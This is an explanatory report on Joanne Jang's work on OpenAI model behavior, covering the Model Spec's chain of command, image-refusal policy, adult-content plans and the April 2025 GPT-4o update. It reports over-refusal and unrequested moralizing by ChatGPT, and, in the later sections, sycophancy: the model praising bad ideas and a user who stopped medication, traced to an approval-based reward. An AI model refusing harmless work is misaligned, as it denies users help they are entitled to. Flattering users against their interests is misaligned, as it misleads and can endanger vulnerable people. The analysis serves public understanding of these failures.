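# Joanne Jang's Public Writing and Views on How AI Models Should Behave

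## Who Joanne Jang is and where her views are recorded

Joanne Jang founded and led the Model Behavior team at OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Model behavior means how a model responds to people, including its tone and personality, what it refuses, and how it handles disputed or personal subjects. Jang also helped start the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI states how it wants its models to behave. In 2025 people argued publicly about ChatGPT's refusals, its flattery, and the attachment some users felt to it, and Jang answered for the company's choices in essays, on Reddit and X, and in interviews.

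### Career

Jang earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then worked on Google Assistant. According to her 2022 MIT Technology Review speaker biography, *Joanne Jang*, she worked there on "uncertainty modeling and conversational mechanics". These roughly concern what a program should do when it is unsure what a person meant, and how it should keep up its side of a conversation.

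According to *Joanne Jang*, an online profile by PrometheusRoot, she joined OpenAI in 2021 and became product lead on DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Her team turned the research model into a product and built its safeguards. The beta opened in July 2022 and soon had more than a million users. Deciding what people could make with it was part of the job from the start. That month she told Michigan Public (2022) that OpenAI was still refining its content rules, which then barred violent, pornographic and hateful images. A little earlier, her *DALL·E 2 update* had announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list while it worked on its safety system, and would speed up as it learned more. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it, and revising the rules. Jang used the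 same idea three years later to defend looser rules for a newer image generator.

PrometheusRoot also credits her with work on the language model GPT-4, the interface that outside developers use to access OpenAI's chat models, text-to-speech, and ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets the chatbot carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. The profile's claim that she spent four and a half years deciding how OpenAI's models should talk cannot be right, because she was still running an image generator in the second half of 2022.

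TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the Model Behavior team, which had about 14 researchers and had worked on every OpenAI model since GPT-4, would join Post Training, the larger group that refines models after their initial training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff about the change in an August memo. He wanted the team's work closer to the core of model development. An outsider could see the move as a loss, because the team was no longer separate, or as a gain, because the people who thought about personality now worked with those who ran the training that produces it.

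Jang did not go with them and instead started OAI Labs, a small group inside the company for inventing and prototyping new ways for people to work with AI. She left OpenAI in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, a column from July of that year, lists her among the senior people who had left since January. It gives no date or reason, and still calls her "model behavior lead", a post she had given up the previous September. The same list includes Max Schwarzer, who ran Post Training when the team Jang had founded moved there.

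### What sets a chatbot's behavior

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. After this stage, it can continue almost any passage in almost any voice, but it has no consistent manner of its own. It gets one mostly from post-training, in which examples and rewards shape how it answers.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to set out the plan. It counts an answer that begins with ethical questions the user ought to consider as a violation, because the user did not ask for a moral lecture. In post-training, a company can train the model to imitate many examples of the kind of answer it wants. It can also let the model write several answers, have people or other models score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring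 answers become more likely. Over thousands of cases, both methods make one way of responding more likely, but neither installs a rule that an engineer could later look up and edit.

Jang described the levers similarly in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She wrote that how alive a model seems depends heavily on "what examples we reinforce, what tone we prefer, and what boundaries we set". She added that the result reflects both deliberate design and how those decisions generalize, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A model that has learned to skip the lecture about tobacco should also skip it for a casino, but it might instead learn never to raise a concern about anything. Its scores on tobacco would be just as good in either case.

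After training, written instructions and other text also shape how the model behaves. A system prompt is a set of instructions that OpenAI or a developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can change the model's behavior from one day to the next without retraining. Users add their own text through their messages and through ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. ChatGPT's memory also supplies facts from earlier conversations. Steerability is how far developers and users can change the model's behavior in these ways. The default is how the model behaves when nobody has told it otherwise, which is what most people get because they never open the settings.

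What users see in ChatGPT depends partly on monitoring, usage policies and their enforcement, which OpenAI describes as layers separate from the model. A blocked request may therefore have little to do with the model's training.

### The Model Spec

Jang began the Model Spec in 2024 with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left the company in August of that year. This attribution comes from StationLM's *OpenAI Podcast*, a machine-made summary of an episode about the Spec with a member of OpenAI's alignment team. The summary misspells Jang's surname. OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in May 2024, at about 10 pages, and the February 2025 version had 63. A month later, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Jang joked about the length by asking readers whether they really hadn't read it in their free time. OpenAI has since added rules for users under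 18 and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

The October 27, 2025 version of the document opens with OpenAI's three aims: to deploy models iteratively in ways that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). The third aim, which is unusually frank for a document of this kind, means that some limits on ChatGPT may exist for OpenAI's benefit, and readers cannot always tell which ones.

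OpenAI does not want the model to pursue these aims on its own initiative. OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, while the model's role is to follow instructions in the right order, even when some people would dislike the result. The argument is that training models to obey only instructions they judged good for society would give OpenAI the power to decide what is moral for everyone who used them. An obvious objection is that OpenAI still has to decide which instructions no one may give. The company responds by keeping these prohibitions few and publishing them.

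The right order is the chain of command. Instructions reach a model from several directions at once and often conflict, so OpenAI assigns an authority level to every rule in the Spec and to every instruction that arrives in use. There are five:

- **Root:** rules that nobody can switch off, whether by a system message or any other instruction.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary through a system message, but that developers and users cannot touch.
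- **Developer:** instructions from whoever has built a product on the model.
- **User:** instructions from the person typing, together with defaults that only an explicit request can change.
- **Guideline:** defaults for things like tone and style, which give way even to a hint from context.

The February 2025 version had a single "platform" level in place of the first two, and the older term appears in discussions from that spring.

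Users can override the lowest level, guidelines, implicitly, but they must ask explicitly to override the level above it, user-level defaults. Tone is a guideline, so a user who writes in slang may get a more casual reply without asking. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so the model should not shift toward a user's opinions merely because the user seems to hold them. A user who wants a one-sided essay can ask for it. OpenAI requires the explicit request because it keeps the change of stance visible.

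OpenAI illustrates the chain of command with two short cases. In one, a user asks the model to roast them. The Spec has a policy against abusing people, and by default the model does not insult anyone. But a user's request outranks that policy, and here the user is the target, so the model should generally comply. If a developer had built, say, a training tool for office staff and told the model to stay civil throughout, the model should decline, because the developer ranks above the user.

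In the other case, a user asks for help making a bomb. This request has the same authority as the request for a roast, because both come from a user. But helping someone build a bomb falls under the hard rules, OpenAI's name for rules at the root and system level, which neither users nor developers can override. A system prompt telling the model to answer every question would therefore make no difference.

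The chain of command determines which rule prevails in a conflict once every rule has a level. Much of the disagreement over what ChatGPT should refuse is about which level a rule should have. OpenAI expects AI to become basic infrastructure, comparable to the internet, and its general test is that it will impose rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use the models. Reasonable people could apply that test to the same request and disagree.

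The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't always behave that way. OpenAI says it usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing and can never cover every situation. In March 2026 it released test scenarios for measuring how well its models comply. It reported broad improvement over time, but noted that older models are at a slight disadvantage because they are tested against newer rules. A sentence in the Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted at a given date, but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT did at the time.

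### The record of her views

Jang has published little. Reletter's *Reservoir Samples* lists three posts on her Substack newsletter, one of which only explains the newsletter's name. The other two, essays from March and June 2025, are her longest statements in her own name. She answered questions on Reddit between the two essays, just after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. She has also posted on X and given interviews to the podcast *Product Rising* in 2024, to TechCrunch about OAI Labs, and to other press. TIME (2025) named her among the people it profiled or interviewed for its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

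| Date | Source | Kind | Whose position |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Note on the newsletter's name | Substack post | Jang's |
| 2022 | *DALL·E 2 update* | Company announcement | OpenAI's, under her name |
| July 2022 | Michigan Public | Press interview | OpenAI's, through her |
| 2024 | *Product Rising* | Podcast interview | Jang's |
| May 2024 onward | Model Spec | Company document | Joint |
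| March 2025 | *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* | Substack essay | Jang's and OpenAI's, mixed |
| Spring 2025 | Reddit session | Public questions and answers | Jang's, as head of the team |
| June 2025 | *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* | Substack essay | Mostly OpenAI's, in her words |
| 2025 | TIME | Magazine profile or interview | Jang's |
| September 2025 | TechCrunch | Press interview | Jang's |
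| Various | Posts on X | Short posts | Varies by post |

The last column involves some judgment, most of all for the essays. Jang uses both "I" and "we" in each essay, and the pronoun is a fair guide to whether she is speaking for herself or for OpenAI. When she reports in March that OpenAI would let people opt out of having its models depict them, she writes "we decided". When she rejects the charge that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, she writes "personally, I don't think that does justice" to the team's work. She speaks more for the company in the June essay. Its subtitle refers to "how we're approaching them at OpenAI", and she thanks Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety work, for thinking the subject through with her. She introduced herself in March as leading model behavior and in June as leading "model behavior & policy".

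The Spec can serve as a record of Jang's opinions only where she endorses a passage elsewhere. OpenAI says that dozens of people have written parts of it, that anyone in the company may propose changes, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. PrometheusRoot's claim that she "led its creation" may well be true of 2024, but readers can't tell from it who wrote a given sentence in a later version.

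Every OpenAI-related item in the table dates from when she worked at the company, so her agreement with its policies counts for less than an independent writer's would. Her admissions count for more, and she made several. In the June essay, for instance, she volunteered that ChatGPT was not yet following the Spec's guidance on answering users who ask whether it is conscious.

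## What ChatGPT should refuse

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Jang used the launch to explain her views on refusals. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the generator could produce photorealistic pictures and alter pictures that users uploaded. Anyone could now upload a photograph of a real person and ask for changes, so the rules also affected people who had never used ChatGPT.

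In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and toward preventing real-world harm. Under a blanket refusal, the model declines any request that touches on a subject such as body weight, race or Nazi symbols, whatever the user wants the picture for. A harm-based rule depends on the picture's likely effects. Blanket rules stop more harmful pictures, but they also cause more over-refusal, where the model declines requests that would cause no real harm. They are also easier to apply, because a system can detect a swastika more reliably than a user's reason for wanting one. Jang gave "more precise technical levers" as one reason OpenAI could loosen its policy, but she published no figures on how well they worked.

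### The case for refusing less

Jang starts from the view that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, mainly because they cannot foresee all the ways people will use the technology. She writes that after every launch, the staff discover uses they had never imagined, including some that look obvious in hindsight.

The programmer Simon Willison highlighted this argument when he linked to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* on his blog that week. A couple of years earlier, when he thought only OpenAI had models worth using, he had felt that San Francisco's cultural values, which he relates to, were being imposed on the whole world. He added that competition had since ended OpenAI's dominance. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a refusal restricts users less when they can take the same request to another company.

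Jang also objects to how people inside a lab tend to talk about risk. She and her colleagues often caught themselves asking "do we really need better meme capabilities" when someone could use the same memes to hurt people. She thinks the question is badly framed, because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case and leaves out how likely that case is. Suppose a million people ask for memes about their friends, and ten of them want to humiliate somebody. Refusing everyone spares ten victims and disappoints 999,990 people who meant no harm. That is a bad trade if the victims would suffer only mild embarrassment, but it might be a good one if the pictures were fake nudes. The argument is a reason to estimate both the harm and the benefit for each kind of image.

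Refusals also cause losses that nobody records, because whatever the user would have made or learned never comes about. Jang attributes the neglect of these losses to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of slow drug approval use for patients who die waiting, but finds it too morbid for her purpose. She also repeats a comparison from her colleague Jason Kwon, that ships are safest in the harbor and "the safest model is the one that refuses everything". This argument alone would favor releasing almost anything, but Jang uses the harm test to limit it.

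### Four decisions about images

OpenAI allowed pictures of public figures and set up a list that let anyone its models could depict opt out. Jang said the company would otherwise have to judge who was "important enough" for protection. OpenAI also allowed hate symbols in educational and cultural settings. A history teacher might need a swastika for a lesson on the 1930s, and a total ban would block that use as well as propaganda. OpenAI loosened this rule while, according to Jang, it was still working on methods for telling such cases apart.

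OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved minors. Jang accepted broad restrictions here, although she had just criticized them as the option that always feels safest. These positions are compatible if the possible harm to a child is much worse, but the rule works only if OpenAI knows which users are children.

The remaining decision concerned "offensive" content. Before the new policy, a user who uploaded a photograph and asked the model to "make this person heavier" or to make someone's eyes look more Asian could get a refusal. Jang says the model had no clear guidelines for such requests, and that refusing the first kind unintentionally implied that being heavier was offensive. Under the new policy, staff had to ask whether their discomfort came from personal taste or from a real risk of harm. An illustrator may want a heavier character, or someone may want to see how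 they would look after gaining weight. The model should make these pictures because they don't hurt anyone.

A harder case is a teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to mock them and types the same four words. A month earlier, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had set out general principles for such cases. When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume best intentions, and it should never question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse. It should decline if a user reveals a harmful purpose, such as taunting a kid at school for being gay. Under these rules, the model would produce the picture unless the teenager revealed that it was meant to mock the classmate.

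OpenAI accepts this kind of result elsewhere in the document. A shopkeeper may ask about common shoplifting methods, and a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI calls the thief's use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and leaves it to its usage policies, which let it act against the thief's account. That works when somebody notices the misuse, but the classmate would have to find out about the picture, work out where it came from, and report it.

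OpenAI still restricted what people could create. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that the company blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed studios' styles, and users were soon making many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. ChatGPT sometimes refused those requests, citing copyright, apparently against OpenAI's policy. Jang did not discuss copyright in the essay.

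### Warnings and lectures

Jang's team had spent some weeks asking the public about bad refusals by the time of the image launch. In February 2025 OpenAI removed the orange boxes that told ChatGPT users they might have broken its content policy. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behavior, announced the change on X and asked people for other cases of unexplained denials. Jang also asked whether ChatGPT had ever refused people "for no good reason" or for reasons they disagreed with, according to The Roznama's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025).

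Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT* quotes Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, who wrote that people should be able to use it as they saw fit, so long as they obeyed the law and did not try to harm themselves or others. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reported, however, that OpenAI had described the removal to TechCrunch as "cosmetic". The content policy stayed the same. Users saw fewer warnings, but the model still refused some of their requests.

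A model can also annoy people by moralizing, which means adding ethical lectures or warnings that the user did not ask for and does not need. OpenAI treats this as a separate fault from over-refusal. In one of its examples, a user asks for a list of racist jokes, and the model should decline with a brief apology. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model declines by explaining that everyone deserves kindness and proposing to celebrate diversity instead.

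In another example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain how company insiders can legally trade their own firm's shares by following the regulator's rules. Refusing because the prompt contains "insider trading" would be a clear mistake, since the user asked about the legal kind.

The rule against moralizing still allows warnings. When a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week, OpenAI wants the model to explain the danger of overdose and mention treatment. OpenAI objects to an answer that opens by saying the model "cannot in good conscience" endorse the habit. Both answers contain much the same medical facts, but a user who feels judged may stop reading before reaching them.

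The rate at which ChatGPT over-refuses is harder to establish. Jang's question on X could bring in examples but not a rate, because people rarely write in about requests that went through. The test scenarios that OpenAI released in March 2026 cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. They can show that a newer model handles a particular kind of request better than an older one, but not what share of harmless requests ChatGPT declines in an ordinary week. A useful measurement would report both that share and the share of harmful requests the model wrongly answers, since a company can easily improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

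### The people in the picture

Jang mostly weighs what users gain against what might go wrong. Her critics point out that the user who gains from a picture and the person harmed by it are often different people, and that the person harmed never consented. Jang does recognize a limit, telling NPR in May 2024 that OpenAI wanted people to have as much control as possible without breaking the law or violating other people's rights (Allyn, 2024, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to ‘responsibly’ make AI erotica*). She and her critics disagree about what those rights include and whether a person should have to claim them.

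An opt-out list leaves it to the people depicted to learn that the model can produce their likeness, learn that the list exists, and apply. Two weeks after the launch, a commentary from UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, described a flood of images of public figures with seemingly few restrictions. It said that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. If politicians with press offices didn't know about the list, people without that help were unlikely to find it.

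Jang replies that an opt-out list open to everyone treats people equally, whatever their status, but so would a rule requiring each person's consent. Her mention of news and satire only touches on the better defense of opt-out. Few politicians would agree in advance to appear in a cartoon mocking them, so a consent rule would end most political satire made with the tool. Opt-out also limits satire, though less, because a politician who dislikes the cartoons can join the list.

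The satire argument has little force when applied to private people, whose case a reader raised in the comments under Jang's essay. A list also seems unlikely to help them, because a user can upload a photograph of a neighbor and the model can make a picture from it without identifying the neighbor.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. When its Sora app launched in September 2025, users could put a living person into a video only if that person had recorded their own likeness and given permission, which they could later withdraw. The rule did not cover the dead, and some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI and King's estate called disrespectful in a joint statement that October. The company paused those videos and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue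 Sora, which had used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI could defend a stricter rule for video because moving, speaking likenesses can deceive people more easily than still ones. Still, Sora showed that the company could ask for consent first without ranking people by importance.

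Jang's argument about unseen losses also applies to harms. A person whose altered photograph circulates in a private group chat may never learn about it, and the user who made it has no reason to tell OpenAI. But a user who is refused knows it and can complain on X, where Jang was asking for examples. If OpenAI relies mostly on its own users for feedback during iterative deployment, it will learn about bad refusals faster than about bad pictures, and its revisions will tend toward permissiveness even when everyone involved is acting in good faith. Jang is right that some benefits of a permissive rule never show up in a complaint, but some of its victims don't either, and we can't tell from her argument alone which group is larger.

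Some critics looked instead at what OpenAI stood to gain. The Decoder pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI placed almost no restrictions on images in its Grok 3 chatbot, and that US AI companies were under political pressure to be "less woke". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had raised a similar suspicion about the Model Spec in February, writing that he would not be shocked to find some "trying to impress the new administration" in its timing or framing, though he had not yet read it in full. According to Tech Edition, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not political and reflected a long-held belief in open discussion.

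The dates give OpenAI some support. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists assuming best intentions among the default behaviors in the May 2024 version. Jang gave her NPR interview that same month, half a year before the presidential election. The ideas were therefore older than both the new administration and Grok 3. Rivals and politics could still have affected how quickly OpenAI acted on them and how it presented them, which is all Brundage had suggested. When Jang rejected the charge that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, she pointed to her team's research, debates and care for users. That is a fair answer to an accusation of cynicism, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the new rules caused more harm.

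### Adult content

Jang had discussed sexual content a year before the image launch. The first Model Spec, in May 2024, included a note that OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and other adult material in age-appropriate settings. When Allyn asked her whether this meant AI pornography, she said that it depended on the definition, and that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period". Deepfakes are realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people. She also said, "If my goal was to create porn, then I would be working elsewhere." She thought ChatGPT should perhaps be able to write a sex scene as creative expression, and that the same principle might extend to images and video if they were not abusive or illegal.

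On the day NPR published the interview, an OpenAI spokesperson told Quartz that the company did not intend to create AI-generated pornography. Jang's answer had been less absolute and closer to what the company later tried to do.

The experts Allyn interviewed disagreed about the risk. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, called the aim admirable but thought the harm might outweigh the benefit. She expected bad actors to exploit any tool that made sexual images or video, and considered text less dangerous, though still useful for something like a romance scam. Renee DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory also saw serious risks, but would rather people get legal material from OpenAI, with safeguards, than from open-source models without any. Her argument depends on users switching to OpenAI, and someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate would still go elsewhere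 because OpenAI would refuse.

In its 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI gave a refusal as the example of a correct response to a request for a steamy story about two people on a train. In the February 2025 version, it accepted either a refusal or a story that stopped short of explicit detail. OpenAI also reported that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode".

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced erotica for verified adults, which *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) described as part of an effort to treat adult users as adults. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. When people criticized the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the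 world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Jang had made much the same argument about images in March.

OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in early 2026. It delayed the launch again to work on other things, though a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". In late March 2026, it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web, drawing on the *Financial Times*, gave several reasons. Engineers struggled to make models write explicit material reliably after training them to avoid it, and when they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. Investors saw little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about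 10 percent of the time in internal tests. That figure does not separate adults mistaken for children from children mistaken for adults, and only the second mistake would have exposed minors to erotica.

OpenAI thus could not yet meet Jang's 2024 condition of an age-appropriate setting. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company also wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before deciding. Her condition did not cover this second reason, which concerns harm to consenting adults who use the product. Jang had set the limits at the law and other people's rights, and by that standard adults could take such a risk for themselves.

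The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, and the restrictions on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had made more progress on separate rules for minors. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which users enter automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Two months later, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found that the product's guardrails did not work as promised. Better age estimates alone would not fix that, because the guardrails also have to work for users the system correctly identifies as teenagers.

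## The default personality and the user's control over it

Unlike a refusal, which affects one request, ChatGPT's personality affects every answer it gives. In her essay on images, Jang argued that AI lab employees should not decide what everyone else may create. Personality is harder to hand over to users, because a chatbot has to answer its first message in some tone before anyone has asked for one, and someone at OpenAI has to choose that tone.

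During Jang's spring 2025 question-and-answer session on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, a user asked whether people would get tools to shape how ChatGPT sounded. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, she replied that OpenAI was working on "a default personality that might be palatable for all users", a goal she called "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". It was also working on a set of ready-made personalities, so that users would not have to invent their own. She thought people would understand a short description more easily than "30 sliders on traits".

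On this view, the default only has to be a decent starting point, because users can change it. OpenAI had announced much the same plan in early 2023, promising better defaults, more customization and more public input. The plan's success depends on how well the controls work and how many people use them.

### Custom instructions and memory

OpenAI launched custom instructions in July 2023 after users complained about having to start every conversation from scratch, according to its *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023). In *ChatGPT can now remember who you are and what you want*, Jang demonstrated them to the journalist David Pierce and described them as a permanent preamble to every question. A teacher could write "I teach third grade" once, and from then on ChatGPT would suit its facts about the Moon to that age group.

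The demonstration also showed how hard it is for a model to apply a standing instruction sensibly. Jang told ChatGPT that she wrote code in Golang, then asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe, and it formatted the recipe as Golang code, which she didn't like. She said OpenAI was launching the feature as a beta partly so that the model could learn when such instructions should apply. Users could shape the model's behavior from the start, but only within OpenAI's safety rules, and ChatGPT did not follow her instruction to include tips on murder in every answer.

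Jang told Pierce that custom instructions might become more interactive, with ChatGPT learning about users while they told it about themselves. Memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, did roughly this, in effect letting ChatGPT write some of its own custom instructions. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) described a demonstration in which Jang typed, in three separate chats, that she had a daughter, Lina, who would soon turn five, that Lina loved jellyfish, and that Lina liked pink. In a fourth chat she asked only for a birthday card for her daughter, and ChatGPT made a pink card with pink jellyfish and Lina's name on it.

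Memory saves people from having to describe themselves, but it also lets ChatGPT change how it treats them without a specific request. Users could ask what it had stored, delete single items, or switch the feature off, but those controls only help people who think to check.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. OpenAI had earlier written that customization works best alongside transparency about why ChatGPT responds as it does, but it did not explain the new default to users.

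The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. When one Reddit user described a business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, recorded a more worrying case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

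By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt as a temporary fix, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison, who published a comparison of the two prompts, at first thought the "vibe" line had caused the problem. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed it hadn't, and that other observers had reported the line had been there much longer.

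In a post quoted by Fortune, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". If he was right that an earlier update was also at fault, going back one version would have removed only part of the flattery.

OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also conceded Jang's point about defaults, saying that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". The second said OpenAI had combined several training changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, and had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

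### How a reward for approval can weaken other rewards

During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. It weighs the signals against each other and trains the model on the combined score.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and it writes one frank answer and one flattering one. The main reward, which covers qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5. A second reward, based on predicted user ratings, gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Which answer training favors depends on how much weight the second reward gets. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.

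| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 | Frank |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.0 | Frank |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 | Flattering |

In the last row, the main reward still scores the frank answer higher by the same three points, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the result. OpenAI similarly said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

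The table also suggests how people who tested each change by itself could have missed the problem. If two adjustments each put 25 percent of the weight on something that favors flattery, the frank answer stays ahead with either one alone, but the flattering answer wins when they are combined. OpenAI often tests such adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each change had looked beneficial individually.

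Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that reinforcement learning will always raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. "Always" is too strong, because the weight given to each reward also matters, but the mechanism is plausible. A model has to get more things right to score higher on accuracy, while a warmer opening sentence may be enough to earn a thumbs-up.

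A thumbs rating also contains less information than the comparisons companies normally use, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. Someone who rates a single flattering answer never sees a franker one. Lambert quoted a remark by John Schulman, who began the Model Spec with Jang, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan, for example, is a poor judge of an answer that criticizes it.

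### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users reacted to the new version. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its manner, had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against the Model Spec. The company launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

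Another weakness of the A/B test was that it collected thumbs ratings, among other measures, and these were also part of the new reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the good result added little evidence that the training had worked as intended. Only the testers had independent evidence, and OpenAI gave it less weight because nobody could quantify it.

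Lambert had some sympathy for the decision. He pointed out that engineers learn to trust measurements over hunches, and estimated that a release like this one involves hundreds of signals. Georgetown Law was more critical. It noted that the launch came in a year when OpenAI had lost much of its safety staff and cut the time it spent on safety testing, and it asked who had approved the release. OpenAI named nobody in its two accounts, so it is unclear whether Jang, whose team was responsible for personality, supported or opposed the launch.

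OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In late July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its fixes, because it had published no technical details and arranged no independent checks.

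### Whether user approval should train the model

On Reddit, Jang said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Her phrasing suggests she thought the company had handled user approval clumsily and could learn to use it well. Several critics thought user approval shouldn't be a training signal.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, argued that the danger of a training reward depends on its source. A model that finds a shortcut to a high score on math problems produces some bad math, whereas a model scored by users may find that it can raise its score by manipulating them. Shear therefore wanted no training reward to come from users, and expected more incidents like this one if OpenAI kept using such rewards.

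Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He also thought the expert testers should have something close to a veto. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quoted his broader charge that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Lambert disagreed with people who saw the flattery as deliberate. He had talked to the people who train model behavior at several labs, and found that user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". They were more worried about making models permissive enough on sensitive topics, which was also Jang's concern that spring. His sources had an interest in saying so, but even if they were sincere, that would not fully answer Mowshowitz, because a reward based on approval can make a model engaging and flattering even if nobody intended it.

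Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, offered another explanation. According to The Decoder, he said the original plan for memory was to let users see the profiles ChatGPT built of them. He said people reacted badly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", which led to training toward extreme flattery. OpenAI's accounts don't mention this, and his posts are weak evidence for it. If the story is true, it supports the critics, because users' objections alone would have pushed the company away from frankness.

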